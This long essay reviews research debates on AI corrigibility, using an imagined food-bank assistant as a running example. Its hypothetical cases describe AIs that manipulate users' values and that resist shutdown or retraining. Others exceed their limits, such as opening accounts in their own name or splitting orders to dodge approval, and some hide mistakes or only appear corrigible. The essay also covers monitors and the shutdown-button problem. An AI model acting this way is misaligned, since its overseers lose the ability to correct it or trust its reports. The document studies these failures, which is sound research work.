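Christiano imagined an AI that talks to him to make him value something without his realising. If anyone asked him beforehand whether he wanted this, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation would be. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted the aim, he would tell it that it had misunderstood him, and it would change its behaviour. If it gave a misleading answer, he could ask related questions until he noticed an inconsistency. To get through this questioning, the AI would have to tell an elaborate set of lies. Christiano thought a clear line separated an AI that lies like this from one that doesn't.

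Shah applied the same idea to the charity. If the AI steers the billionaire towards administrative costs because it has noticed that he is very frugal, it is corrigible, but not if it does so because this will make charities easier for it to assess. Ideally, it would describe all the arguments it expects to convince him and ask which way of being convinced he would endorse. Shah admitted that testing an AI's motives in such a case would be hard.

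Armstrong thought Christiano's version of corrigibility was better than any other he had seen, but that it did little to help a billionaire who wants to learn about charities. He also thought it was trivially easy to mislead people with true answers. For example, a valet who meant to influence his employer's will could say he was trying to help his employer write it to the best of his abilities.

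Wei Dai described an AI with no hidden aim. It tells Christiano that, by its best understanding of moral philosophy, he should probably value X, and it offers to go through the main arguments on both sides. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its clear explanations make it very convincing. Christiano could question it for hours, get honest answers and still end up persuaded of something false.

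Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, not one that removes the possibility of moral error. People make such errors when they deliberate alone, and an AI that understood the danger could be careful about irreversible commitments. He also suggested that compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and other social changes of the last few centuries may have done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they never endorsed. Dai replied that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the AI's own habits would determine the rest. He wanted an AI at least as competent in moral philosophy as in persuasion. Christiano agreed that this was a separate problem worth listing, but considered it much less urgent than corrigibility.

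The appeal to motive deals well with a valet who secretly favours one grandnephew, but it doesn't help an honest valet choose thirty photographs. To do that, he needs to know something about what the billionaire would find relevant. He probably needs to know much less than Armstrong's fourth step requires, because the billionaire can say "show me more of the others" if the selection looks odd. The charity lesson is different because the valet is also changing the billionaire's sense of what looks odd.

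In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes reviews several attempts to separate good counsel from manipulation and finds none that solves his problem. Max Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms accepts that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Another idea is to build an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes sees a lot in its favour, but he most wants AI to explain important and unfamiliar truths, and he doubts that anyone can teach well without caring whether the pupil understands. Because beliefs and desires are closely connected, an AI that works hard to correct people's beliefs will also shape their desires.

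His objection has less force for routine consultation. The food bank's assistant can try to help the director understand the three vans without favoring one. It still has to choose which three to show her, but it can explain how it chose them.

### Alice's two instructions

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler version of the senile billionaire's problem. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Asking her again won't settle which instruction should count, because she will be answering while she wants the fast food.

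Carroll and colleagues let a person's ratings depend on a state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change. If *R*(*a*, θ) is how the person rates action *a* in that state of mind, and the surrounding situation stays the same, an AI could try to maximise either of these totals:

ratings at the time = Σₜ *R*(*a*ₜ, θₜ)

ratings by the original person = Σₜ *R*(*a*ₜ, θ₀)

In their main example, the AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that adds up his ratings at the time will convert him. An AI that goes by his original ratings won't expose him, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that relied on a patient's first preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns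 of thought he would otherwise have come to question.

Nobody can tell from the numbers which total is right. If the AI had instead introduced Bob to regular exercise, which he hated at first and then loved, the same figures would apply to a welcome change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each one either risks influence that people would find undesirable or is impractically cautious, requiring the AI to do nothing in many settings. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

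### What the director would want on reflection

Christiano would go by a person's *preferences-on-reflection*, meaning what they would prefer after thinking long and well, rather than what they say now. He explained this in the discussion under *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), his post on whether people with trustworthy AI systems could copy any strategy that hostile systems might use to gain lasting influence.

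Dai doubted that a corrigible AI could compete, because it would respect its user's short-term preferences even when they were strategic mistakes, and so would do worse than an AI that didn't. Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like a wish to make money and stay in control of the company that makes it, not "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai objected that the earlier essays had used far narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Christiano seemed to him to be using narrow preferences to argue that an AI would be safe, and broad ones to argue that it could compete.

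In reply, Christiano said that corrigibility is about short-term preferences-on-reflection, and that his 2017 essay *Corrigibility* makes no sense otherwise. The essay calls for AI that keeps people informed and in effective control. But a user of a powerful AI often can't tell whether they are in control, so merely believing that they are doesn't satisfy their wish to be. "Remain in control" and "be well informed" have to mean what the user would mean by them on reflection.

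For example, the director may feel fully in control because she gets a tidy report every month, even though the assistant has opened all the supplier accounts in its own name and she couldn't cancel an order without its help. She has never complained because she has never thought about it. If someone explained the arrangement to her, she would say she had lost control months ago. An assistant that went by her present feelings would leave the accounts alone, while one that went by what she would want on reflection would give her the passwords.

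The phrase still confused people, partly because a preference can be "short" in several ways. Issa Rice, a commenter, listed six, and Christiano said which he meant:

| What varies | Short | Long | Christiano's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the preference looks | The coming week | The next twenty years | Short |
| How the AI chooses | By the person's estimate of the next action's value | By working towards a goal | Short |
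| How much the person has thought | What they say now | What they would say after long thought | Long |
| How far the AI searches | It misses surprising consequences | It finds them | Neither; this measures the AI's ability |
| What the AI aims at | Whatever the person wants, as such | The particular things they want | Either |
| What the person can do with a plan | Understand the reasons for it | Check it by some procedure, perhaps with help from other AI systems | Neither |

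A chess player's long-term preference is to win. Her short-term preference is the move that looks best at a glance, and her short-term preference-on-reflection is the move she would make now if she had a week to study the position first. Abram Demski worried that an AI serving short-term preferences would feed people sweets, which they like but avoid only for their future health. Christiano answered that he ranks near-term events largely by their later consequences, so his short-term preferences already account for his health.

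Rice pointed out that people often disagree with what they would think on reflection, so an AI that followed their reflective preferences would often make them unhappy. Christiano thought that if an AI understood people well enough to follow this discussion and still decided not to be corrigible, it would probably be right on average. Dai saw a conflict between following reflective preferences and the original idea of corrigibility, because an AI that believes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running will work against the user's attempts to switch it off. Christiano replied that being corrigible differs from satisfying preferences-on-reflection, and that people may want to enforce corrigibility for robustness even where they would on reflection prefer something else.

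One way for the assistant to do this is to let its predictions about what the director would want on reflection add questions but never remove them. If it thinks she would, on reflection, want to hear about the supplier accounts, it can tell her, and if it is wrong it has wasted a minute of her time. If it thinks she would, on reflection, be glad not to hear about the refrigerators, it should ask about them anyway. If she tells it to stop and it thinks she would, on reflection, regret that, it should still stop. The assistant gives up some of the benefit of predicting her well, but if it is mistaken about what she really wants, it can then do little more than annoy her.

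### Learning how to reflect, and for whom

Once Dai understood what Christiano meant, he thought the claim that "corrigibility is relatively easy to learn" implied much less than it had seemed to. An AI might correctly learn that its user wants to be consulted and kept in control, but still go wrong in two ways.

The assistant might not learn how the user wants to reflect. If it extrapolates their thinking incorrectly, it could conclude that on reflection they wouldn't want it to be corrigible. Suppose the director makes up her mind by talking to her deputy and sleeping on it. An assistant that instead imagines her reflection as an ever-longer list of costs and benefits may decide that she would come to see questions about free refrigerators as a waste of time.

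The AI might also model the wrong person's reflection. Dai's examples were a user who exists only in some alien's simulation, and a real user whose present state of mind the AI has misread, so the reflection starts from the wrong place. The food bank's assistant could make a more ordinary mistake by working out in great detail what the previous director would have wanted, because most of the emails in its files come from him.

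Dai wrote that neither condition was obviously easy to meet, and that he wasn't sure anyone had defended or even stated them. Christiano agreed that an AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, that nobody has clearly defined the right thing, and that this seems to be the main way to fail. He thinks the best available stand-in for a person's actual preferences is what they would say after some idealised reflection. But he admits that this could fail, for instance if the person after reflection turned out to be selfish and opposed to their earlier self.

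This weakens the case that knowing when to consult is easier than knowing values. The assistant can learn to predict what the director would say today from her reactions, but predicting what she would say on reflection requires knowing a good part of her extrapolated preferences. The supplier accounts suggest that the assistant sometimes needs to know only a small part, since almost anyone would object once they understood.

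*Legitimate Deliberation* (Demski, 2025) proposes weighing people's answers by how they reached them. Demski imagines an AI that fully trusts whatever its trainers will tell it later. If it expects them to say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But it would trust their later approval just as much if it had manipulated them into giving it. Demski would therefore train the AI to discount feedback it obtained by manipulation or by seizing control of the feedback process. He also mentions states in which people don't trust their own thinking, such as dreaming, drunkenness and exhaustion, and notes that courts may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk.

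By this standard, if the director approves the three-year supply contract by text at midnight after a double shift, the assistant should probably ask again in the morning. But if she tells it at midnight to cancel the contract talks, it should cancel them, because an assistant that can dismiss her refusals as tiredness can evade her control. Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values, and lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy. One commenter added that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict, and may lead to different conclusions depending on which an AI applies first.

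### Asking someone who can't judge

In some of the hard cases that Dai put to Shah in 2021, things may go badly even though the AI asks. In one, a friend sends the user a new moral argument about a decision the user is about to make. The user's AI isn't sure the message is safe to show, because a hostile AI may have won over the friend and be using him to win over the user.

As with his other fallbacks, Shah advised that the AI explain its worry, make sure the user understands the possible consequences, and go with the user's decision. Dai thought people would then either read such messages and eventually fall for one, or refuse to read them and cut themselves off from discussing philosophy with anyone else. Shah suggested the AI point out that equally persuasive arguments exist for the opposite view. Dai answered that those arguments might be just as unsafe to read, and that the AI could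 say the same about nearly any message.

In a separate discussion, Christiano was more hopeful about defending against such attacks. An attacker has to predict a message's effect in order to mislead someone with it, and he expected that an equally capable AI on the reader's side could make the same prediction. Dai had in mind an argument whose error is philosophical, so that neither the reader nor the reader's AI could find it.

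In another of Dai's cases, a user asks for help becoming more faithful to a religion, a cause or a moral view. Shah thought the AI could help, perhaps after warning of the risks. He thought it wouldn't be terrible if a few people locked themselves into bad values, as long as the great majority did not. Dai expected the practice to spread, because people gain status within a group by showing loyalty to it, and others copy them to avoid falling behind. Shah expected most people to stop short of making themselves unable to change their minds.

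In both cases the AI recognises an important decision and brings it to the right person, so neither case counts against the claim that knowing when to consult is easy. But they show that an assistant can consult its principal whenever it should and still help them make a terrible choice. Shah and Dai disagreed about how much this matters. Shah estimated, using what he called very fake numbers, that a failure of alignment was 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to threaten humanity's survival. Dai put it at one to five times.

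Some evidence suggests that people hand their judgment to an AI even when no hostile message is involved. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's wording unchanged. In others, the AI declared someone "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about them, without asking what the user cared about. A few users later regretted messages the AI had drafted for them, saying things such as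 "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or does next. They stress that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. But among the conversations users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. An assistant that learned from such ratings when to hand decisions back to users would learn to do so less often than some users later wished.

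## Do mistakes about when to ask correct themselves?

The food bank's assistant will sometimes act when it should have written to the director first. If she has to find every such mistake herself, the assistant's safety depends on how closely she watches it. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano argues that a good enough assistant would help her find them. Although it knows her preferences only roughly, it knows that she would like it to know them better, so it has a reason to look for its own errors, report them and accept her corrections.

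Christiano thinks most agents would rather build other agents that share their own preferences. If an assistant that cares slightly too much about cheap food sets up a second program to run deliveries, it will want that program to care too much about cheap food as well, and any error in copying may distort the goal further. A corrigible assistant would want the delivery program to share the *director's* preferences, including those it hasn't yet understood. He therefore thinks designers only have to get "close enough". He compares a series of AI systems, each designing the next, to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slope leads back to the path after a small stumble, instead of on a balance beam.

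Christiano also applies this argument to iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). When developers combine many copies of a model into a stronger system, the system's values may drift. He expects the system to detect and manage the drift unless it is large enough to destroy corrigibility. Developers could then watch for distinct failures instead of worrying about every slight deviation.

He calls this picture a simplification. Some tiny changes to a mind would still make it fall, so developers have to build agents in which such changes are unlikely. He thinks act-based agents meet this condition. The argument does not cover an agent that jumps to "a completely different part of the landscape".

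In a 2020 discussion, the commenter Vaniver pointed out that people use the basin to claim both that a corrigible agent will stay corrigible, because it notices and corrects its own drift, and that a partly corrigible agent will help its makers finish the job. Vaniver found the second claim less plausible, because it requires there to be no dead ends near full corrigibility. Some flaws are easy to repair. If an AI follows only polite instructions, its user can politely tell it to follow all instructions. But Steven Byrnes imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it won't cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, since the frogs would almost never come up, yet it would resist any attempt to remove the exception.

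### Seven visible mistakes and three hidden ones

Suppose the assistant handles 100 kinds of decision and fails to ask about ten of them when it should. The director notices the effects of seven, such as when an invoice mentions a three-year contract or a logo appears on the shelter door. Each time, she tells the assistant that it should have asked, and from then on it does. In the other three, the assistant turns down a retired cook who offered free classes, lets the deadline for a small grant pass because the forms are long, and deletes old messages from former residents. The director never hears about these decisions, so she never corrects them.

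The assistant now handles 97 kinds of decision properly instead of 90. But the director, who has seen seven mistakes and then none, may conclude that it has learned when to ask, and give it more freedom. If 20 new kinds of decision come up each year and the assistant makes mistakes at the original rate, it will get two of them wrong, and on average 0.6 of those mistakes will be hidden. After ten years it will be making about nine kinds of hidden mistake, three times as many as now, though still only 3% of the 300 kinds of decision it then handles.

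The director needs some way to see these mistakes. Suppose the assistant lists everything it did without asking, which comes to 1,000 entries a month, and the three hidden kinds of mistake make up 1% of them. If she reads 20 entries at random each month, she has an 18% chance of finding one of these mistakes in the first month and a 91% chance within a year. If the three kinds are equally common, she has only about a 17% chance of finding all three within the year. The entries also need enough detail to reveal a mistake, since one that reads "answered an enquiry" would hide the case of the cook.

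She also needs honest reports. In the discussion under *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano said he sees a basin at all because of his test, which is to ask an AI what it is trying to achieve. The test is better at catching bad aims than oversights. If the director asks the assistant what it was trying to achieve when it turned down the cook, it can truthfully answer that it was saving her time. But she can only ask if she knows about the cook. The assistant would be more helpful if, after each correction, it searched its past decisions for similar ones and showed them to her.

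Finally, the assistant has to understand her corrections as she means them. When she complains about the logo, it might conclude that it should ask about refrigerators, about logos, or about any offer from outside the charity. If it learns to ask about any outside offer, it will also start telling her about people like the cook, so one correction will fix two mistakes. If it learns only that she dislikes seeing logos on the door, it may accept the next sponsor's gift without asking and put the logo in the newsletter, which she seldom reads, so she is unlikely to notice the mistake.

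### A principal who changes

In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked which version of the user the basin surrounds. Suppose an AI honestly persuades its user of something false. If corrigibility means serving the user as they originally were, nothing pulls the AI back towards the original belief, so there is no basin. If it means serving the user as they are now, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by influencing the user.

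Christiano answered that it had to be the current user. He accepted that the AI, the user or anything else in the world could move the basin. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they want, so that they would be no worse off than if they had reflected without it. Dai worried that even small errors about how people want their values to change could compound, and that corrigibility would do nothing to stop this.

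Something similar could happen with consulting. Suppose the assistant turns down small offers for two years without telling the director. At first she would have wanted to hear about them, but by the end she thinks of refusals as the assistant's job, and would say so if asked. By her present standard this is no longer a mistake, although the assistant's behavior hasn't changed. This may be harmless, since people delegate more to a colleague they have worked with for years. But she may also have forgotten how much she used to learn from those offers. Someone could find out by showing her a dozen that the assistant refused and then asking again whether she wants to hear about them.

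### Goals that drift

Byrnes doubts that a corrigible agent would reliably stay corrigible. He argues that training can keep improving an AI at anything developers can measure, such as predicting text, but that nobody has a measure of corrigibility, partly because it depends on the AI's motives. Staying corrigible therefore depends on the AI monitoring itself. It has to understand corrigibility, want it, and know itself well enough to preserve it, and anything it learns could change any of these.

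He illustrates this with an AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants. It reads a psychology textbook and realises how much she loves her best friend. From a book on consciousness, it concludes that the friend in some sense exists inside the supervisor's mind. Because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it begins to care about the friend too. Then it considers that the supervisor might turn against the friend, and resolves to help her with everything except hurting him. It is no longer corrigible, and it won't want anyone to remove the exception.

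Rohin Shah thought this could happen but saw no reason to be especially pessimistic about corrigibility, since other goals could drift too. An AI whose goal was to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, alter itself accordingly, and end up working for free. Shah also disagreed that drift was likely just because there were many ways to drift. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, yet most glasses in a house are intact because the people handling them know what they are doing. He expected intelligent agents to get better at keeping their goals stable, just as an adult who knows that certain buttons would scramble their brain can avoid pressing them, while a toddler might not.

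Byrnes replied that an agent can't know what a thought will do to its goals until it has had the thought, and by then it may not want to change back. He wants to still care about reducing suffering in ten years, and he knows of no way to guarantee that he will. He agreed that this is a problem for AI with any goal, but he objected to people expecting the basin to solve it. An AI might eventually learn to keep its goals stable, but it might become dangerous first.

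Byrnes admitted that his story was made up and treated the AI too much like a person, and he thought the same of the original argument for the basin. Neither side had experimental evidence. He suggested some protections, including a saved earlier version of the agent that could undo later changes. Developers could try a modest form of this with the food bank's assistant by running last year's version on this year's decisions and showing the director every case in which the two versions differ on whether to ask her. This would reveal drift but miss any mistake that both versions make.

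### Learning to ask when she would notice

In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's research, one participant suspected that the broad basin leads AIs to *seem* corrigible. A capable AI might spend 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do and 1% on whether it could safely stop. Corrections would then only make it better at seeming corrigible.

Christiano replied that such an AI was never in the basin. He claimed that an agent inside it won't slip out gradually, so a betrayal has to be a distinct event that developers can look for. They could search for situations that provoke it, perhaps helped by a second AI with access to the first one's internal workings. They could also look inside the model for signs that it is considering betrayal. The other participant thought this would make a hidden 1% less dangerous or harder to hide, but wouldn't prevent it. Christiano's standard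 was that developers should be much more likely to find a dangerous situation in training than the AI is to encounter one in use.

An assistant could end up only seeming corrigible without planning to betray anyone. The director's seven corrections fit the rules "ask about whatever she would want to decide" and "ask about whatever she would notice" equally well, because she can only correct what she notices. An assistant that learned the second rule would pass every test she gave it and keep turning away cooks. Her random checks of the list can distinguish the two rules because they include cases she wouldn't otherwise have noticed.

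### A ship tested on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen argues that this kind of correction stops working when it matters most. He imagines engineers who have to build a new type of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks and the drag. After that, they learn nothing more from the tests, but the ship still has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare for that, they need a theory of how waves strain a hull and salt weakens its parts.

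Gillen thinks AI developers have no such theory. They can train an AI on examples of a fault until the fault disappears, but they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the AI to pass the tests. The equivalent of the storm comes when the AI has helped run ten large research projects, improved its own design, and thought hard about why it does what it does. The AI can't help much in advance because it, like its developers, has to guess what it will be like by then. He concludes that this route to a corrigible AI is almost certain to fail.

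A commenter asked why the AI couldn't warn people when it was beginning to change. Gillen agreed that this could happen, but he expected many changes to be too quick, since people usually realise all at once that they don't endorse one of their habits. The commenter answered that people take a long time to *drop* a habit, and often lose their religion in stages. Gillen thought the loss of faith was a decent comparison, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, but said that doubts often build up before the person acknowledges them.

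Another commenter argued that if an AI knows its job is to look after someone's interests, and that it doesn't yet fully know what they are, it will do more of the correcting itself as it becomes more capable. Gillen accepted that some flaws would correct themselves, but worried about flaws that a consistent agent has no reason to change, like the exception for frogs. Seth Herd, who had argued that following instructions tolerates more error than acting on imperfect values, now agreed that "there really isn't much of a basin". He still thought that AI of roughly human ability could help predict how later versions might go wrong.

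Gillen's argument is strongest for AI that redesigns itself. The food bank assistant's work changes slowly, and next month's purchases will mostly resemble this month's, so its performance now is a fairly good guide to its performance later. That guide could fail with something like the bequest of tenanted flats, which nothing in the assistant's ordinary work has prepared it for.

### Do human values have a basin too?

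Christiano offers the basin as a reason to prefer corrigible AI to AI that learns a person's values and then acts on them. Dai questioned this in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). He pointed out that a person and their corrigible AI together form an agent, whose values may be a distorted version of those the person ought to act on. The person may have absorbed a bad ideology, or may choose advisers who never disagree with them. The pair will end up with the right values only if their mistakes about values also correct themselves. But if they do, an AI that had learned the person's values slightly wrong might also recover, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

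One commenter guessed that both basins exist but are very thin in some directions, so people would have to be careful. An AI that examined its own reasoning by its best current standards might remove errors faster than it added them. The commenter noted that this would make a good value learner look a lot like a corrigible AI. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, because he estimated that at most three people in the world were working full-time on the relevant philosophy for AI.

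Another commenter thought the advantage of corrigibility was that it avoids *lock-in*, where a mistaken set of values becomes permanent. A value learner might lock in its best guess, while a corrigible AI leaves the question open. Dai answered that a corrigible AI could still help a closed-minded person lock in their mistakes. With a value learner, developers might be able to inspect what it had learned about how people want their values to change, and notice if it was unsafe.

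Dai's argument matters most over long periods and for fundamental values. When the assistant fails to mention a contract, the director only has to find out and object to correct it. She doesn't first have to discover what she ought to value. If the assistant had learned her values slightly wrong and acted on them without accepting correction, her objection might change nothing. So corrigibility keeps its advantage for ordinary mistakes about when to ask, even if Dai is right that it can't guarantee a good outcome in the end.

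### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He introduced this proposal, "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), in *0. CAST* (2024). If an AI also has the goal of curing cancer, it has a reason to avoid being shut down before it succeeds. Under CAST, it would work on cancer only because its principal had asked it to. Harms disagrees with Christiano's view that corrigibility will emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

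Such an AI wouldn't always do what its principal would like. In one of Harms's examples, Alice sends her agent out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. It knows that she is sad and that ice cream cheers her up. An AI acting on her values would buy some, but a corrigible one wouldn't, because she hasn't asked for it.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an agent that asks for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, but in one example the agent acts first. It finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether its principal left it that way on purpose. She can reopen the door if the agent wrongly closes it, but the food will spoil if the agent wrongly leaves it open. So it closes the door and tells her. The agent needs to know very little about her values to choose the mistake she could correct, though it does have to know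 that spoiled food might matter to her.

Harms's version of the basin relies more on people than Christiano's does. In his version, an almost-corrigible AI won't protect its flaws, so its makers can find and remove them. He answered Dai's question about human values by noting that people with unusual preferences generally defend them instead of trying to become more normal, which suggests that a slightly wrong set of values has no tendency to correct itself. But Harms wasn't sure the basin would overcome the "anti-natural" pressure that Yudkowsky expects to make capable agents less corrigible.

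Harms published serious doubts in November 2025. The first concerned a formula he had proposed for how much power an AI leaves its principal:

power = E[*v*(outcome if the principal acts on *v*) − *v*(outcome if the principal acts on *v*′)]

Here *v* and *v*′ are sets of values drawn at random from those a person might have. Each outcome is scored by *v*, and the principal's actual values are *v*′ in both cases. Harms meant the formula to reward an AI for letting the principal's actions make a difference.

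Suppose *v* is a wish for fresh food and *v*′ is a wish for more shelter beds. Fresh food scores 10, beds score 0, and ruining the charity scores −100. An obedient AI provides whatever the director orders, so it scores 10 − 0 = 10. Another AI obeys her when her order conflicts with her real values, and ruins the charity when her order matches them. It scores 10 − (−100) = 110. If *v* and *v*′ are the same, the terms cancel, so ruining the charity doesn't lower its score. Since people's orders usually agree with their values, an AI that maximised this formula would usually choose ruin. Harms abandoned the formula. He took some comfort in having warned readers not to trust his mathematics, but said that none of the other researchers who read it seemed to have noticed the problem.

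His second doubt, which he credited to Gillen, was about the picture of a basin. Two AI systems may be almost equally corrigible but have very different internal designs, so a nearly corrigible AI might need an almost entirely new design to become fully corrigible. Such a large change could make it much worse. One reader replied that developers might need only small changes, and could check the result carefully after a large one. But the same reader guessed that as AI became smarter, flattery would earn slightly more reward than corrigibility, so ordinary training would push the AI out of the basin. This guess is more plausible because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked undermining the users' judgment.

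Harms also came to expect that developers would stop seeing flaws in an AI long before it was deeply corrigible. He still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, because a near miss might be recoverable. A reviewer of *0. CAST* similarly thought that the advantage is real but weaker and less reliable than the picture of a basin suggests.

### Little evidence either way

Potham and Harms's paper proposes a way to test what they call the "corrigibility attractor hypothesis", but reports no results. They would train models of different sizes, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to be corrigible and nothing else, then check whether the models stay corrigible through further training and long periods of use. This would mainly test whether corrigibility lasts. To test whether it grows, researchers would have to start with partly corrigible models, let them help with their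 own correction, and see whether flaws that nobody had pointed out also disappeared.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work on CAST had followed. It seems that still no published experiment has tested the basin directly, though two have come close.

*Corrigibility Transformation* tests whether AI accepts correction. In one experiment, a simulated agent that picks unripe fruit under supervision receives a signal that changes it to pick ripe fruit. Standard training methods did not produce corrigible behaviour, but a specially modified goal did. In another, three language models had to write code that passed a set of tests. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Prompting them to pursue the modified goal greatly reduced incorrigible behaviour. These results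 are encouraging for visible mistakes, since a correction is useless if the AI resists it. However, the models did not have to find any of their own flaws.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies whether models notice that they are going wrong. The researchers interfered with a model's internal activity while it was answering, and counted how often it broke off and tried again. Prompting a large model to monitor itself raised this rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. A smaller model trained on artificial examples of self-correction tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more successful than before. The researchers tried only one training recipe and don't treat the result as a general rule. If it holds for consulting, an assistant trained on examples of admitting mistakes might apologise to the director more often and still never mention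 the cook.

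## Does deference conflict with being a capable agent?

An assistant could accept every correction for years and still stop deferring to its director once it became much more capable. In a 2018 comment on Christiano's research plans, Yudkowsky explained why he expects this of almost any AI trained to defer. He expects it even though he grants that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values do.

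### A mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky compares deference to the false belief that 51, which is 3 × 17, is a prime number. A superintelligence with this belief could pack 51 tins into three boxes, count 17 in each, and still believe it. It would have to accept the losses the belief caused, never learn a way around it, and never repair the part of its mind that maintained it, while reasoning well about everything else. Yudkowsky thinks a fairly short program could describe such a mind, but he doesn't think anyone could produce one by collecting examples of what people imagine would follow if 51 were prime. Nearly everything else the mind learned about numbers would contradict the belief.

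He makes a similar point with a person who has to defer to baby-eating aliens. He can just about imagine someone of average intelligence doing so if they were strictly trained from childhood to respect the aliens. He finds it much harder to imagine that deference surviving in someone with an IQ of 1,000 who understands the aliens exactly, has worked out decision theory and can rewrite their own mind. This person thinks differently from the aliens, and the further they follow their own thinking, the less reason they find to obey.

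With some reluctance, Yudkowsky also mentions a person brought up to have faith in the Bible, whose way of thinking would eventually break down if they kept getting smarter. One commenter agreed that a value resting on a factual error wouldn't survive better thinking, but replied that a wish to let other people run their own lives needn't rest on one. The commenter has such a wish and asked what was supposed to destroy it. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky had treated two claims as one. Adults with settled values wouldn't want to defer to the aliens, but it doesn't follow that a person brought up to defer would stop. Both objections are fair. The examples explain what Yudkowsky means by "anti-natural", but they don't show that deference is anti-natural. To show that, he needs to explain why better thinking would remove it.

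### Simple, but hard to teach

Yudkowsky and Christiano can agree that corrigibility is simple and still disagree about whether it is easy to get:

| Sense of "easier" | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter to state | Probably | Probably, though people may never write it down |
| Quicker to learn from examples | No. Training will find something that only resembles it | Yes. A model may need to be only a little larger to be corrigible as well as good at its task |
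| More tolerant of error | No. Small irregularities can break it in unusual situations | Yes. Developers can leave a wide margin around catastrophic behaviour |
| Likely to last | No. Greater intelligence works against it | Developers can keep training and testing as situations change |

In another critique, published in 2018 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, Yudkowsky describes the difficulty of training an AI to do one thing and *only* that thing. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Similarly, the food bank's director can check that her assistant asked about every contract in a test, but she can't rule out that it has another aim that will matter later.

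Christiano agreed that this was a real problem. He hoped to solve it with the same kinds of search and internal inspection he proposed for detecting a planned betrayal, which he considered hard but saw no reason to be very pessimistic about. He also expected developers to keep training the AI on whatever situations arose, so his plan doesn't rely on corrigibility carrying over to new ones. He gave alignment methods a more than one in three chance of continuing to work as AI grows, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that they won't.

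In an exchange with Max Harms, another researcher argued that nobody understands corrigibility well enough to label examples of it correctly, so an AI trained on those labels will learn what *looks* corrigible to the labellers, including their mistakes. Harms thought an imperfect result might still be good enough to test and improve. The problem is less serious for consulting, because the director is the authority on whether she wanted to be asked about a purchase such as the van, even if she can't say whether an assistant is corrigible.

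### Why an agent would protect its goals

MIRI restated its case in 2025, in online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces the relevant parts. MIRI starts from the conflict that Soares and colleagues described, in which an agent does worse by its present goal if someone changes that goal. The agent therefore has a reason to resist the change, even if it places no intrinsic value on keeping its goals. Similarly, most people would refuse a pill that made them want to murder, even though they would enjoy the murders after taking it.

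MIRI argues that the skills that make an AI useful also make this worse, because solving problems largely means getting around obstacles. When the food bank's wholesaler closes for a week, a good assistant finds another. If orders above £500 need the director's approval and she takes two days to reply, the same resourcefulness could lead the assistant to split a £2,000 order into five orders of £400.

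MIRI's researchers looked for an agent that would let people switch it from one goal to another with a button. Making both goals equally rewarding gives the agent no reason to interfere with the button, but only until circumstances change. Suppose the assistant expects a score of 100 whether or not the director presses the button. If a freezer then breaks down and the assistant expects only 60 from carrying on, it can gain 40 by frightening her into pressing the button. Another fix amounts to making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. If such an AI ensures that people press the button after every setback, it will conclude that setbacks won't happen, so it has a reason to do this. MIRI held workshops with mathematicians on the problem, but nobody found a really good answer.

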